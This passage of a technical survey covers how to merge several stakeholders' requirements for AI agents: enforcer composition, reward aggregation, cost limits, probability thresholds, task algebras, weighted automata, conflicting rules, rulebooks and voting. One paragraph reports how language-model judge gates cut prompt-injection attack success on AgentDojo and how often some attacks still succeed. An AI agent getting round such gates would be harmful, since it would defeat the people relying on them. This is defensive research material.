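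When enforcers suppress single actions, their order can matter even for safety rules. Suppose a security team forbids logins after three failed attempts, and its enforcer suppresses any later authentication. If the bank's enforcer comes first, it receives an authentication followed by a transfer and passes both on. The security team's enforcer then removes the authentication, so the transfer goes through without one. In the other order, the authentication never reaches the bank's enforcer, which therefore suppresses the transfer.

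Sometimes running two enforcers in sequence fails in either order. Suppose the regulator requires a notification immediately after every transfer, and its enforcer inserts any that are missing. The customer forbids notifications at night, and a second enforcer suppresses them. After a transfer at night, the output breaks the rule of whichever enforcer ran first. A single enforcer for both rules would suppress the transfer, but neither rule alone gives a reason to do that.

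Enforcers that only hold actions back can fail in the same way. When a three-action trace goes through the enforcers for the even and odd rules above, the output does not obey both rules, whichever enforcer runs first. If the even rule's enforcer runs first, it releases two actions, and the odd rule's enforcer passes on only one of them. If the odd rule's enforcer runs first, it releases all three, and the even rule's enforcer then releases two.

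Enforcers for two guarantee properties, such as "somebody approves" and "somebody authenticates", can run in either order. Further actions can't undo either property, so both enforcers eventually release everything or the output stays empty. But combining a guarantee property with a safety property can fail. Suppose an agent proposes a balance enquiry, an unauthenticated transfer and an approval. If the approval rule comes first, its enforcer releases all three actions when the approval arrives. The enforcer for the bank's rule against unauthenticated transfers then halts the session before the transfer, so the output contains an enquiry without an approval. If the bank's rule comes first, the approval never reaches the approval enforcer, which releases nothing.

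A shared buffer avoids the problem of order by releasing actions only when both rules hold. This is sound if an empty output is acceptable. But for the even and odd rules, it would hold back every infinite trace forever, even though every such trace obeys both rules.

### Asking before acting

Series composition fails when an enforcer bases its decisions on actions that never take place. In *Composing Security Policies with Polymer*, Lujo Bauer, Ligatti and Walker address this by dividing each policy for a Java program into two kinds of methods. A query method returns a suggestion for how to handle an action that the program tries to take. Other methods update the policy's state when the system follows that policy's suggestions. A higher-level policy can therefore query several policies before anything happens and choose among their suggestions.

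In the login example, the higher-level policy could suppress an action if either policy suggests suppressing it. The security team's policy would suggest suppressing the authentication, so the authentication would not take place and the bank's policy would not record it. When the agent then proposed the transfer, the bank's policy would suggest suppressing that too. The result doesn't depend on the order in which the two policies are evaluated.

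Inserted actions need the same treatment, because an action that one policy requires may violate another. *PoCo* is a language for policies with obligations to act before, during or after an event, and one of its design goals is to resolve conflicts between policies and obligations. In *Types and Effects for Non-interfering Program Monitors*, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker check for such interference before the program runs with a type system that tracks the effects of each policy's code.

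*Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) studies controllers that can neither wait nor stop, because they must respond at every tick of a clock. The paper's enforcers change an event only when it would break a safety rule, and there are often several acceptable replacements.

This choice matters when two enforcers run in series. Suppose a controller sets two signals, A and B. One rule forbids both being on, and another requires them to be equal. If the controller turns both on, the first enforcer may turn B off. The second enforcer, which must make the signals equal, may then turn B back on. If the enforcers instead exchange their sets of acceptable replacements, only "both off" appears in both sets. As with shields, the sets may have nothing in common at a later step, so engineers have to check the merged rule in advance.

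### Monitors that make mistakes

Some rules depend on judgements that no automaton can make exactly, such as whether an email contains personal data. An agent's gate may then use a language model as a judge. Ray gives bounds for a gate that blocks a call if any of several judges flags it.

Suppose two judges check the same rule, and the gate blocks a call if either objects. If each judge misses 10% of violations and wrongly objects to 5% of acceptable calls, the gate misses between 0% and 10% of violations and wrongly blocks between 5% and 10% of acceptable calls, depending on how often the judges make the same mistakes. Adding a second judge for the same rule therefore never makes the gate miss more violations, but it can make the gate block more acceptable calls.

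When each judge checks a different rule, adding judges still increases the number of wrongly blocked calls, but each rule has only one judge to catch its violations. With 20 rules, and judges that each independently reject 5% of acceptable calls, the gate would block about 64% of acceptable calls. The merged rule may be easy to express and realizable, but enforcing it with fallible judges could make the agent nearly useless.

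Blocking a call can also change what the agent does next. Ray ran a small language-model agent through 949 episodes of AgentDojo, with and without a gate. A strict gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For a more lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Error rates measured for each gate separately may therefore not hold when several gates run together, because each gate changes the calls the others receive.

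## Can rewards, cost limits and probability thresholds be merged?

Developers often state requirements as numbers instead of rules that a trace either obeys or breaks. They may give an agent a reward to maximise, a limit on its average costs or a probability with which it must keep a rule. "And", "or" and "not" then need numerical counterparts, and the obvious candidates often give wrong results.

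### Adding rewards

A reinforcement-learning agent learns a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the agent tries to maximise the expected total, usually with later rewards discounted. The simplest way to merge two stakeholders' rewards is to add them.

Suppose the bank and the customer each need a total reward of at least 3. One policy gives the bank 10 and the customer 0, and another gives each of them 4. Only the second meets both requirements, but the first has the higher sum, 10 to 8. Doubling the weight of the customer's reward reverses the order, with totals of 10 and 12, but a third policy that gives the bank 0 and the customer 10 would then score 20. The (4, 4) policy beats (10, 0) only if the customer's weight is more than 1.5 times the bank's, and beats (0, 10) only if the bank's weight is more than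 1.5 times the customer's, so no positive weights make it beat both.

Ranking policies by the smaller of the bank's and the customer's total rewards would select (4, 4). But merging the two rewards by taking the smaller one at each step doesn't produce this ranking. If the assistant serves the bank and the customer in turn, then at each step one of them gets nothing, so the merged reward is always 0.

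Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that this problem is general. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. In their definition, it expresses an objective if it ranks all policies in the same order as the objective does. The definition is this strict because training rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the imperfect ones matters too. If any Markov reward expresses a merged objective, so does some weighted sum of the stakeholders' rewards.

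This holds because a policy's expected total depends linearly on how often it takes each action in each state. If the merged ranking depends only on the stakeholders' totals, policies with the same stakeholder totals must tie, so the merged reward must also give them equal totals. When the values of some linear functions determine the value of another in this way, that function is a weighted sum of them plus a constant.

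Apart from degenerate cases, no Markov reward can rank policies by their lowest total, by the number of thresholds they reach, by one total once another has reached its threshold, or by one stakeholder's reward strictly before the others'. A reward can't express even a single threshold, such as "the customer's total is at least 3". The threshold divides policies into two groups, but randomising between a better and a worse policy gives an intermediate expected reward, so a reward can't produce just two levels. Skalse and Abate point out that specialised algorithms can still learn several of these objectives.

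Developers also merge preferences by fitting one reward to comparisons made by many people. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) shows that common fitting methods, including the Bradley–Terry loss, can violate Pareto optimality, so the fitted reward may fail to rank one option above another even when every person prefers the first. This can happen with only three people, and allowing polynomial rewards of some fixed higher degree doesn't prevent it.

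### Sets of acceptable policies

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies whether a reward can express a set of acceptable policies, which might seem easier than expressing a full ranking. The paper considers policies that always take the same action in the same state. Under its weaker criterion, a reward expresses a set if every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one.

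Suppose the payments assistant can check a customer's identity at login, at payment, at both or at neither. The regulator requires at least one check and the customer accepts at most one. A reward of 1 per check expresses the regulator's requirement, and a reward of −1 per check expresses the customer's:

| Policy | Regulator's reward | Customer's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check at both | 2 | −2 | 0 |
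| Check at login only | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Check at payment only | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Check at neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum gives all four policies the same total reward. No other Markov reward works either, because "both" and "neither" together earn as much as "login only" and "payment only" together, whatever the rewards for checking and skipping at each point. The two acceptable policies therefore can't both earn more than each unacceptable one, so Markov rewards are not closed under "and" under this criterion.

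Markov rewards are not closed under "or" if all acceptable policies must tie for the best total, which is the stricter criterion that Abel and colleagues treat as standard. One reward makes "login only" the single best policy, and another does the same for "payment only". But any reward that makes both policies optimal also makes checking and skipping equally good at each point, so all four policies are optimal.

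The difficulty disappears if the reward can depend on whether a check has already happened. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that LTL and reward machines (automata that make the reward depend on past events) can express an exclusive-or ordering that Markov rewards cannot.

Developers can test whether a merged set has a Markov reward by using Abel and colleagues' polynomial-time algorithm, which uses linear programming to find one or show that none exists. The answer applies only to the given environment. A set may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. In the researchers' tests on small random environments, the share of sets with a Markov reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

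### Cost limits

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises a reward while keeping one or more expected costs within limits. To see how such limits combine, we can describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which is how often the policy is expected to take each action in each state. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) lists the linear conditions these frequencies satisfy. The frequencies can't be negative, and each state's frequency must equal the flow into it from the previous step.

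These conditions define a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. An expected cost is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so each limit makes one flat cut through the shape. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the result of finitely many cuts is still a convex polytope. Cost limits are therefore closed under "and".

Suppose the assistant can approve a request automatically, send it to a human reviewer or decline it. Each mix of these three actions is a point in a triangle with the corners "approve all", "review all" and "decline all". The bank's limit A, at most 30% automatic approvals, cuts off the "approve all" corner. The review team's limit B, at most 40% reviews, cuts off the "review all" corner. The policies that meet both limits lie in the remaining region.

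"A or B" forbids only the policies that break both limits. These form a small triangle against the side between "approve all" and "review all", and removing it leaves a notch in that side. For example:

- 80% approvals and 20% reviews obeys B.
- 20% approvals and 80% reviews obeys A.
- 50% approvals and 50% reviews, halfway between them, obeys neither.

No collection of cost limits can allow the 80/20 and 20/80 mixes but forbid the 50/50 mix, because any linear limit that holds at two points also holds halfway between them. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) allows curved limits, such as a maximum distance from an expert's behaviour, but the allowed set must still be convex, so it cannot include the first two mixes without the third. A developer can instead solve one problem for each alternative and keep the best result. With ten independent "either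 … or" rules, this can mean solving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 problems.

The negation of A is "more than 30% automatic approvals". This isn't a cost limit, because cost limits include their boundary, but "at least 30%" comes close. The negation of "A and B" can't be approximated by cost limits in this way. Approving 40% and declining 60% breaks A, and reviewing 50% and declining 50% breaks B, but an equal mix of the two has 20% approvals and 25% reviews, so it obeys both limits.

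Joining limits with "and" can produce a combination that no policy satisfies. If customers also demand that the assistant decline at most 20% of requests, the three limits together cover only 90% of requests. No policy can then meet all three, although any two are compatible. Linear programming detects such conflicts when it searches for a policy.

Cost limits also apply to averages, not to individual runs. In the earlier example, tossing a coin to choose between the policies worth (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each stakeholder 5 on average, which satisfies "at least 3 each" in expectation, although every run leaves one stakeholder below 3. A stakeholder who needs protection in every run can instead set a limit of zero on the expected number of violations.

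### Probability thresholds

Suppose an assistant keeps each of two rules with probability 0.9. It keeps both with probability at least 0.8, because each rule fails in 10% of runs and the failures may all happen in different runs. The probability is 0.81 if the failures are independent and 0.9 if they always coincide.

In general, the failure probabilities add up. A hundred rules that each hold with probability 0.99 have no joint guarantee, because each rule may fail in a different 1% of runs. If the failures are independent, the assistant keeps all the rules in about 37% of runs. If we don't know how the failures are related, each rule must hold with probability 0.9995 to guarantee that all hundred hold together with probability 0.95.

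An exact merger has to keep the two original thresholds as separate conditions, because a single threshold on the merged rule can't replace them. "Both rules hold with probability at least 0.8" is too weak, since it allows each rule to hold in only 80% of runs. Any higher threshold is stricter than what the stakeholders asked for.

"Or" has two meanings, because a threshold of 0.9 can apply to two rules together or to each one separately. If one rule holds in half of all runs and another holds in the other half, at least one holds in every run, but neither reaches 0.9. "Not" also has two meanings. The negation of "the assistant logs in with probability at least 0.9" is "the assistant logs in with probability below 0.9". The statement "with probability at least 0.9, the assistant fails to log in" is much stronger. An assistant that logs in half the time satisfies the negation but not the stronger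 statement.

If developers have a model of the environment, they can calculate the joint probability instead of relying on the worst case. The model's state has to record whether a violation has occurred, so that developers can assign a cost of 1 to the first violation and none to later ones. The expected cost is then the probability of a violation, so a limit on this probability is an ordinary cost limit. *What Can Be Enforced?* uses such a cost for the safety of whole episodes. If there are several rules, developers can assign one cost to the first violation of any rule, which gives the joint threshold, or define a cost for each rule, which keeps the thresholds separate.

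### Classifiers as rule conditions

Classifiers used in rules, like the judges in an agent's gate, can miss true cases or raise false alarms. Negating the condition swaps the two error rates. For example, a detector of personal data might miss 10% of the messages that contain it and flag 5% of those that don't. If the same detector is used to recognise messages without personal data, its miss rate is 5% and its false-alarm rate is 10%.

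Suppose the assistant must block messages that contain personal data unless the customer has consented, so the rule's condition is "personal data and not consent". The data detector has a miss rate of 10%, and a second classifier judges consent with a miss rate of 8% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. If these rates hold in every combination of cases, the assistant fails to block at most 10% + 2% = 12% of forbidden messages, because either the detector misses the data or the consent classifier wrongly reports consent. The consent classifier's misses instead cause the assistant to block messages that the customer agreed to.

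A developer may have tuned a classifier to keep misses rare by accepting more false alarms. If another stakeholder applies "not" to that classifier, its frequent false alarms become misses. A merged specification therefore needs both error rates for every classifier. However a condition combines classifiers with "and", "or" and "not", the probability that it is wrong is at most the sum of their overall error probabilities. This bound requires no further assumptions.

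### Combining tasks that an agent has learned

Stakeholders may want to reuse trained agents instead of training a new one on the merged requirements, but averaging the agents' behaviour usually doesn't work. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of a rat that has learned two routes to a large piece of cheese, one by way of a small blue piece and the other by way of a small pink piece. Averaging the two routes might take the rat straight to the large piece, missing both small ones.

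Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, show that exact combination is possible under strong assumptions:

- All tasks share the same states, actions and transitions, and no transition is random.
- Each episode ends when the agent reaches one of a set of goals.
- Rewards differ between tasks only at the goals, where each task gives either a high or a low reward.

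"And" then takes the smaller of two rewards at each goal, "or" takes the larger, and "not" swaps high and low rewards. Averaging the rewards would be wrong here too, since it would partly reward goals that satisfy only one task.

To combine learned behaviour, the agent needs more than an ordinary value function, which gives the expected total from each state under the best policy. Such a function reflects only the best goal for one task, which may not be the goal that two tasks share. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore train an extended value function Q(s, g, a), the value of taking action a in state s on the way to goal g. It includes a large penalty for ending at any other goal. The operations become:

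- and: min(Q₁, Q₂)
- or: max(Q₁, Q₂)
- not: Q_all + Q_none − Q

Q_all is the value function for the task in which every goal is desirable, and Q_none is the one for the task in which no goal is. For each combined task, the agent picks the action with the highest value over all goals, without further training.

In an environment with four rooms, the agent learned two tasks, reaching either of the top two rooms and reaching either of the left two. It could then solve all 16 tasks that can be built from these two with "and", "or" and "not". With 40 goals, it needed 7 base tasks, compared with 40 for an earlier method that supported only "or". In a video game, an agent trained to collect blue objects and to collect squares could also collect objects that were blue or square but not both. This exclusive-or causes no difficulty because the reward depends only on which object the agent collects,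 whereas in the identity-check example the reward would have to depend on two separate decisions.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) explain in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* why the algebra is closed. Under its assumptions, a task is just a set of desired goals, and the subsets of any set are closed under intersection, union and complement. The agent therefore needs only Q_all and Q_none. For each goal, it uses the values from Q_all if that goal is in the combined task's set and from Q_none otherwise.

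This method fails when transitions are random. Suppose action x leads to goal 1 or goal 2 with equal probability. Action y leads to goal 1 with probability 0.6, action z leads to goal 2 with probability 0.6, and both otherwise lead to an unwanted goal. Action y is best for goal 1 alone, and z is best for goal 2 alone. For "goal 1 or goal 2", x always succeeds, but taking the larger of the separate values favours y or z. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that in some random environments every non-empty set of goals has a different optimal action, so 16 goals could require 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 separate solutions.

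They also tested agents whose moves sometimes went in the wrong direction. With 16 goals, both methods came close to the best possible returns when slips were rare. As slips became more common, returns fell more with the original method than with the one based on goal sets. They suspect that errors accumulate over successive operations, especially "not", which combines three learned functions, whereas "and" and "or" only select values from their inputs.

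The task algebra also specifies only where an agent ends up, not what it must avoid on the way. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) adds penalties for passing through unwanted regions. One version minimises how many of these regions the agent passes through and keeps the general "not" operator. The other prioritises avoiding particular regions but can't negate a combined task directly. Users have to move each "not" inward until it applies to single tasks, and the agent has to learn those negated tasks separately. Because the penalties only discourage violations, a strict safety rule still needs a shield.

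### Automata that compute scores

Weighted automata are a more general language for numerical requirements. Each transition has a weight, and the automaton computes a trace's score from the weights of the transitions it takes. If a nondeterministic automaton has several runs on a trace, the score is the highest value of any run, or the least upper bound if there is no highest. *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2010) shows which kinds of weighted automata are closed under four operations: maximum, minimum, complement and sum. As in signal temporal logic, the maximum of two scores corresponds to "or" and the minimum to "and", but here "not" is 1 minus the score. The sum has no counterpart among yes-or-no rules, but it is useful for costs such as energy.

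| Score of a trace | Maximum | Minimum | Sum | Complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite traces: largest weight | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Finite traces: last weight | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Finite traces: total, deterministic | no | no | yes | yes |
| Finite traces: total, nondeterministic | yes | no | yes | no |
| Infinite traces: largest weight | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Infinite traces: largest recurring weight, deterministic | yes | yes | yes | no |
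| Infinite traces: largest recurring weight, nondeterministic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Infinite traces: smallest recurring weight | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Infinite traces: long-run average, deterministic | no | no | no | no |
| Infinite traces: long-run average, nondeterministic | yes | no | no | no |
| Infinite traces: discounted sum, deterministic | no | no | yes | yes |
| Infinite traces: discounted sum, nondeterministic | yes | no | yes | no |

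Some automata value a run by the largest weight that appears in it infinitely often. If the weights are only 0 and 1, these are Büchi automata, so the deterministic ones are again not closed under complement.

Discounted sums correspond most closely to the rewards of reinforcement learning. Deterministic discounted-sum automata can add two stakeholders' scores or reverse one, but they can't in general express the lower of two scores.

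The proof for totals over finite traces shows why the minimum is difficult. Suppose each step serves either the bank (a) or the customer (b), and the merged score should be the smaller of the two counts. If an automaton could gain weight by going round a loop of a's, a long run of a's would push the score up without limit, although the number of b's hadn't changed. So no loop of a's can add weight, and neither can a loop of b's. On a trace of n a's followed by n b's, only the steps outside such loops can contribute, and the number of states limits how many of these there are. The automaton's score therefore stays bounded as n grows, although the correct score is n.

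Long-run averages are not even closed under sum. Chatterjee and colleagues define the average of an infinite trace as the lowest level to which its running average keeps returning. Suppose the assistant serves the bank and the customer in alternating blocks, each far longer than everything before it. Each party's running average falls close to 0 while the assistant serves the other, so both long-run averages are 0, and so is their sum. But an automaton that adds the weights step by step scores the trace at 1, because the assistant serves one of them at every step. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that no automaton of this type computes the sum correctly on all traces.

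Stakeholders can sometimes avoid these failures by turning their scores into yes-or-no rules before merging them. The rule "the score is at least 3" defines a property, and two scores both reach 3 exactly when the smaller one does. For discounted sums, Chatterjee and colleagues prove that this property is omega-regular if no trace has a score close to the threshold. In that case, small changes to the weights don't alter the property, and Büchi automata can combine such properties with "and", "or" and "not". The same holds for deterministic long-run averages. Without a gap around the threshold, the property may not be omega-regular.

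## What can be done when merged requirements conflict?

If a language is closed under intersection, every merged rule has a formula, but there may be no system that can obey it. Suppose a customer demands "grant every request" and an operations team demands "never grant during maintenance":

- customer: G(request → grant)
- operations: G(maintenance → ¬grant)

Each rule is realizable, because an assistant that always grants requests obeys the first and one that never grants them obeys the second. The rules are also jointly satisfiable, since a trace in which no request arrives during maintenance can obey both. But the assistant controls neither the requests nor the maintenance. If a request arrives during maintenance, the assistant must break one of the rules, so no system can guarantee that it will meet both.

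Realizable properties are therefore not closed under intersection, though they are closed under union, because a system that meets one of two properties also meets their union. A merged LTL formula can be satisfiable but not realizable, so testing satisfiability is not enough. Testing realizability takes more computation. Satisfiability is in PSPACE, whereas Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that realizability is complete for doubly exponential time.

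A small concession sometimes resolves the conflict. If the customer accepts G(request → F grant), the assistant can wait until maintenance ends. This still fails if maintenance can last forever, so the operations team must promise that it will end. Both parties have to agree to these changes, since no operation on the two original formulas produces them.

*Combining Partial Specifications using Alternating Interface Automata* (Janssen, 2020) shows how such conflicts build up when specifications separate inputs from outputs. A merged specification covers every input that any of the originals covers, but allows only the outputs that all of them allow. In the paper's example, button b of a drinks machine gives tea or tea with milk under one specification, and coffee with milk or tea with milk under another. Together they allow only tea with milk. Adding a specification that allowed only black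 coffee would leave no drink to dispense.

### Rules from lawyers and ethicists

The curtain rules discussed earlier are written in SLEEC, a language for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, describe how they developed it with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. The response in a rule can have a deadline, a fallback for a missed deadline ("otherwise") and exceptions ("unless"), which they call defeaters. One rule for a firefighting drone is:

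when CameraStart then SoundAlarm unless personNearby then GoHome unless temperature > 35

Later defeaters (exceptions to a rule) override earlier ones. For example, a drone normally sounds an alarm when it starts filming. If a person is nearby, it flies home instead. If the temperature is above 35 °C, there is probably a fire, so the drone may film without doing either.

Defeaters set priorities within one rule, but they can't settle every conflict between two parties' rules, because a defeater's condition depends only on current values. If one rule should give way during another rule's 30-minute ban, an engineer first has to add a value that indicates whether the ban is in force.

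Five experts who wrote rules in SLEEC found two other restrictions. Every prohibition needs a time limit, so SLEEC can't exactly express the bank customer's permanent ban on sending after revocation. A response also can't join two events with "and", but this matters little for merging, because two rules with the same trigger, one for each event, have the same effect as a joined response.

The tool compared the rules in pairs and found many problems, all of which the experts confirmed:

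| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at the start | 17 | 21 |
| Conflicts | 8 | 3 |
| Redundancies | 22 | 6 |
| Rules left | 9 | 16 |

The dressing robot's conflicts arose mainly because different experts had written the same rule with different names for the robot's capabilities. The experts resolved each conflict by deleting a rule.

A rule set that passes these checks can still conflict with an engineer's requirements. One rule for the dressing robot concerns calling support after a fall. Another gives a user who abandons dressing two minutes to agree to a retry before the robot calls support. The two rules are compatible, but the design also required support calls to go through within one minute, so the robot couldn't comply if a user fell and then abandoned dressing. A domain expert agreed to relax the one-minute deadline.

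### Conflicts that appear only in some situations

Feng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of conflict. In a vacuous conflict, triggering a rule always leads to a violation. For example, one rule requires a robot to open the curtain within 30 minutes of a request, and another forbids opening it for 40 minutes after the request. The robot can satisfy both rules only if the user never asks.

In a situational conflict, no rule has been broken yet, but earlier events have made it impossible to obey all the rules from then on. Suppose the robot must open the curtain within 40 minutes of calling support, but must not open it for 30 minutes after a request. If the robot calls support at minute 0 and the user makes a request at minute 10, with the curtain still closed, the ban lasts until the deadline has passed.

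The robot could have avoided this by opening the curtain as soon as it called support, so a situational conflict doesn't by itself make the rules unrealizable. These two rules are unrealizable if the robot can't choose when to call support. For example, if the user asks at minutes 0 and 20 and the robot has to call support at minute 5, the bans cover minutes 0 to 50, which runs past the deadline at minute 45.

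Feng and colleagues' tool looks for required actions that are banned for the whole time in which they could be done. Every conflict it reports is real, but it misses some that don't yet block a response when the rule is triggered. In the nine case studies, it found 20 situational conflicts, each involving two or three rules. It found no vacuous conflicts, probably because the stakeholders had already reviewed the rules by hand. The situational conflicts each depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 values the system measured, so they were hard to find without a tool.

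When stakeholders fixed problems of any kind, they added a rule in 60% of cases, refined one in 23%, removed one in 10% and merged rules in 7%. The stakeholders co-authored the paper but had no part in developing the tool.

Comparing rules in pairs can miss conflicts that involve three or more rules. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three rules: A requires B within 5 hours, B requires C within 5 hours, and A forbids C for 10 hours. No two of these rules make A impossible, but all three together do.

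Tools also miss conflicts that depend on what words mean. If a low battery requires a robot both to mute notifications and to send the user a warning, a checker that treats these as unrelated events misses the conflict. Feng, Marsso and colleagues use a language model to suggest how events are related, remove logically inconsistent suggestions and ask stakeholders to review the rest. They also recommend fixing conflicts before redundancies, because if two rules make A impossible, every other rule triggered by A looks redundant, and a stakeholder might delete one that matters once the conflict is fixed.

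### Ranking the rules

A company can rank its stakeholders and consider their rules in that order, accepting each rule unless it conflicts with those already accepted. This requires an algorithm that detects conflicts and a language with "and". The result can still be written in the language, because it is the accepted rules joined with "and".

However, the result depends on how the rules are grouped. Suppose the payment network ranks first with "at least 100 euros", a branch second with "at most 50" and the bank third with "at most 200". If the company takes the rules in order, it rejects the branch's rule and accepts the bank's, which leaves transfers of 100 to 200 euros. But if the branch and the bank merge their rules first, the merged rule is "at most 50". The company rejects it because it conflicts with the network's rule, and ends up with no upper limit.

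Rejecting a whole rule is also wasteful if the rule conflicts with the others only occasionally. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) avoids this for self-driving cars by measuring how badly each outcome violates each rule. For example, a speed-limit rule can measure how long the car exceeds the limit, so a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible.

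A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with a priority ordering that may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. No outcome counts as infeasible, so even if every outcome is bad, the car can choose one that no other outcome improves on.

In one example, a car approaches an obstacle and has four options:

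- a: stop behind the obstacle
- b: stay in the lane and pass too close to the obstacle
- c: cross the lane boundary and pass at a safe distance
- d: do the same as c on a longer path

The rule against being blocked ranks highest and the rule favouring short paths ranks lowest. The rules on lane keeping and clearance rank between them, but neither ranks above the other. Under this rulebook, b, c and d are all better than a, and c is better than d, but b isn't ranked against c or d. Ranking lane keeping above clearance makes b the best option, and the reverse ranking makes c the best.

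Censi and colleagues prove that three changes preserve every strict preference a rulebook already expresses:

- ranking two rules that were unranked
- replacing two equally ranked rules with a weighted sum
- adding a rule below all the others

Adding a rule above existing ones in the ranking can reverse earlier preferences, so a stakeholder who joins late can be sure of preserving the others' preferences only by accepting the lowest rank.

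There are at least two ways to merge two parties' whole rulebooks. One is to pool the rules without ranking either party's above the other's. One outcome is then at least as good as another only if both original rulebooks rank it so. The order of merging doesn't matter, but the merged rulebook leaves outcomes unranked wherever the parties disagree. Another way is to rank all of one party's rules above the other's. This preserves the higher-ranked party's strict preferences, but the result depends on which party is ranked higher. Both methods produce another rulebook.

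The choice of ranking can have serious consequences. In one simulation, two vehicles appeared in front of a car too late for it to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake. When the rulebook ranked avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault above avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there. Censi and colleagues argue that regulators should set such priorities after public debate, instead of leaving them to engineers. Their company's rulebooks had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

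When a rulebook ranks all its rules strictly, its ordering is the one used in minimum-violation planning. The planner looks for a plan that violates the top rule as little as possible, then breaks ties with the next rule, and so on. This produces a plan rather than a new rule. Whether a plan violates a rule as little as possible depends on what else the system could have done, so no fixed set of traces expresses this requirement for every system. When a party adds a rule, the planner needs all the original rules again, because the old plan doesn't show which alternatives came close.

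### Finding a compromise

Belief merging selects the outcomes closest to what all the parties want. Suppose the bank wants customers to log in with text-message codes (s) and the regulator wants an authenticator app (t), but the system can support at most one. The distance between two outcomes is the number of facts on which they differ.

| Outcome | Distance from the bank's demand | Distance from the regulator's demand | Total |
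|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Codes only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| App only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The merged result is "exactly one of the two". The parties' demands and the system's limit are all Horn formulas, in which each clause (a group of facts or negated facts joined with "or") contains at most one fact without a negation. The merged result is not a Horn formula, because it requires s ∨ t, which contains two such facts. Whenever two outcomes satisfy a Horn formula, so does the outcome that keeps only the facts true in both. Here that outcome is "neither", which the merged result excludes.

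To stay within Horn formulas, the operator could add "neither" to the result, which would leave only the system's original limit. It could also choose one of the two methods, which would favour one party. In *Belief merging within fragments of propositional logic*, Creignou, Papini and colleagues (2014) describe a general way to adapt merging operators so that the result stays within any chosen fragment that has a closure property like that of Horn formulas. They also examine which of the standard requirements for belief merging the adapted operators still satisfy.

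Merging all the demands at once by adding their distances gives the same result in any order. Merging them in stages can change the result, because a compromise from an earlier stage doesn't record how many parties supported each side.

### Voting on rules

Majority voting can produce a contradictory set of rules even if every voter is consistent. Suppose the bank, the regulator and the customer vote on three rules:

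- A: grant every request that the assistant accepts
- B: never grant during maintenance
- C: accept requests during maintenance

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | yes | yes | no |
| Regulator | yes | no | yes |
| Customer | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Each party's set of rules is workable. The bank's assistant turns requests away during maintenance, the regulator's grants them, and the customer's accepts them without having to grant them. But the majority adopts all three rules, which conflict when a request arrives during maintenance.

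Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem isn't limited to majority voting. Suppose a procedure treats all voters alike and decides every proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition. If the agenda contains two propositions and their conjunction, the procedure can't guarantee a complete and consistent result, even if each voter's votes are consistent.

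Majority voting is safe if every conflict contains two rules that are incompatible on their own. If a majority supported each of them, at least one voter would have supported both, and that voter's own set would be contradictory. If conflicts can involve up to k rules, requiring more than (k − 1)/k of the votes for each rule is enough. Fewer than 1/k of the voters then oppose each rule in a conflict, so at least one voter supports them all, which is impossible if every voter is consistent. The situational conflicts in Feng and colleagues' case studies involved at most three rules, so a threshold above two thirds would have been enough for those. With only three voters, however, that threshold requires unanimity, and none of the three rules above would pass.

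The parties could also vote on the rules one at a time and skip any rule that conflicts with those already adopted. The result would be consistent, but whoever sets the voting order would decide which rule is skipped. In this example, it would be the last rule in the order.

### Choosing the strictest answer

A system can also collect a decision from every policy and apply the strictest. If the only decisions are "allow" and "deny", this is deny-overrides, which Cedar follows when a "forbid" rule matches. Pathak and Jain (2026), in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, rank four decisions from strictest to most lenient: deny, quarantine, flag, allow. When their system evaluates policies in parallel, it applies the strictest decision. The order of evaluation doesn't affect the result, and adding a policy never makes the result more lenient.

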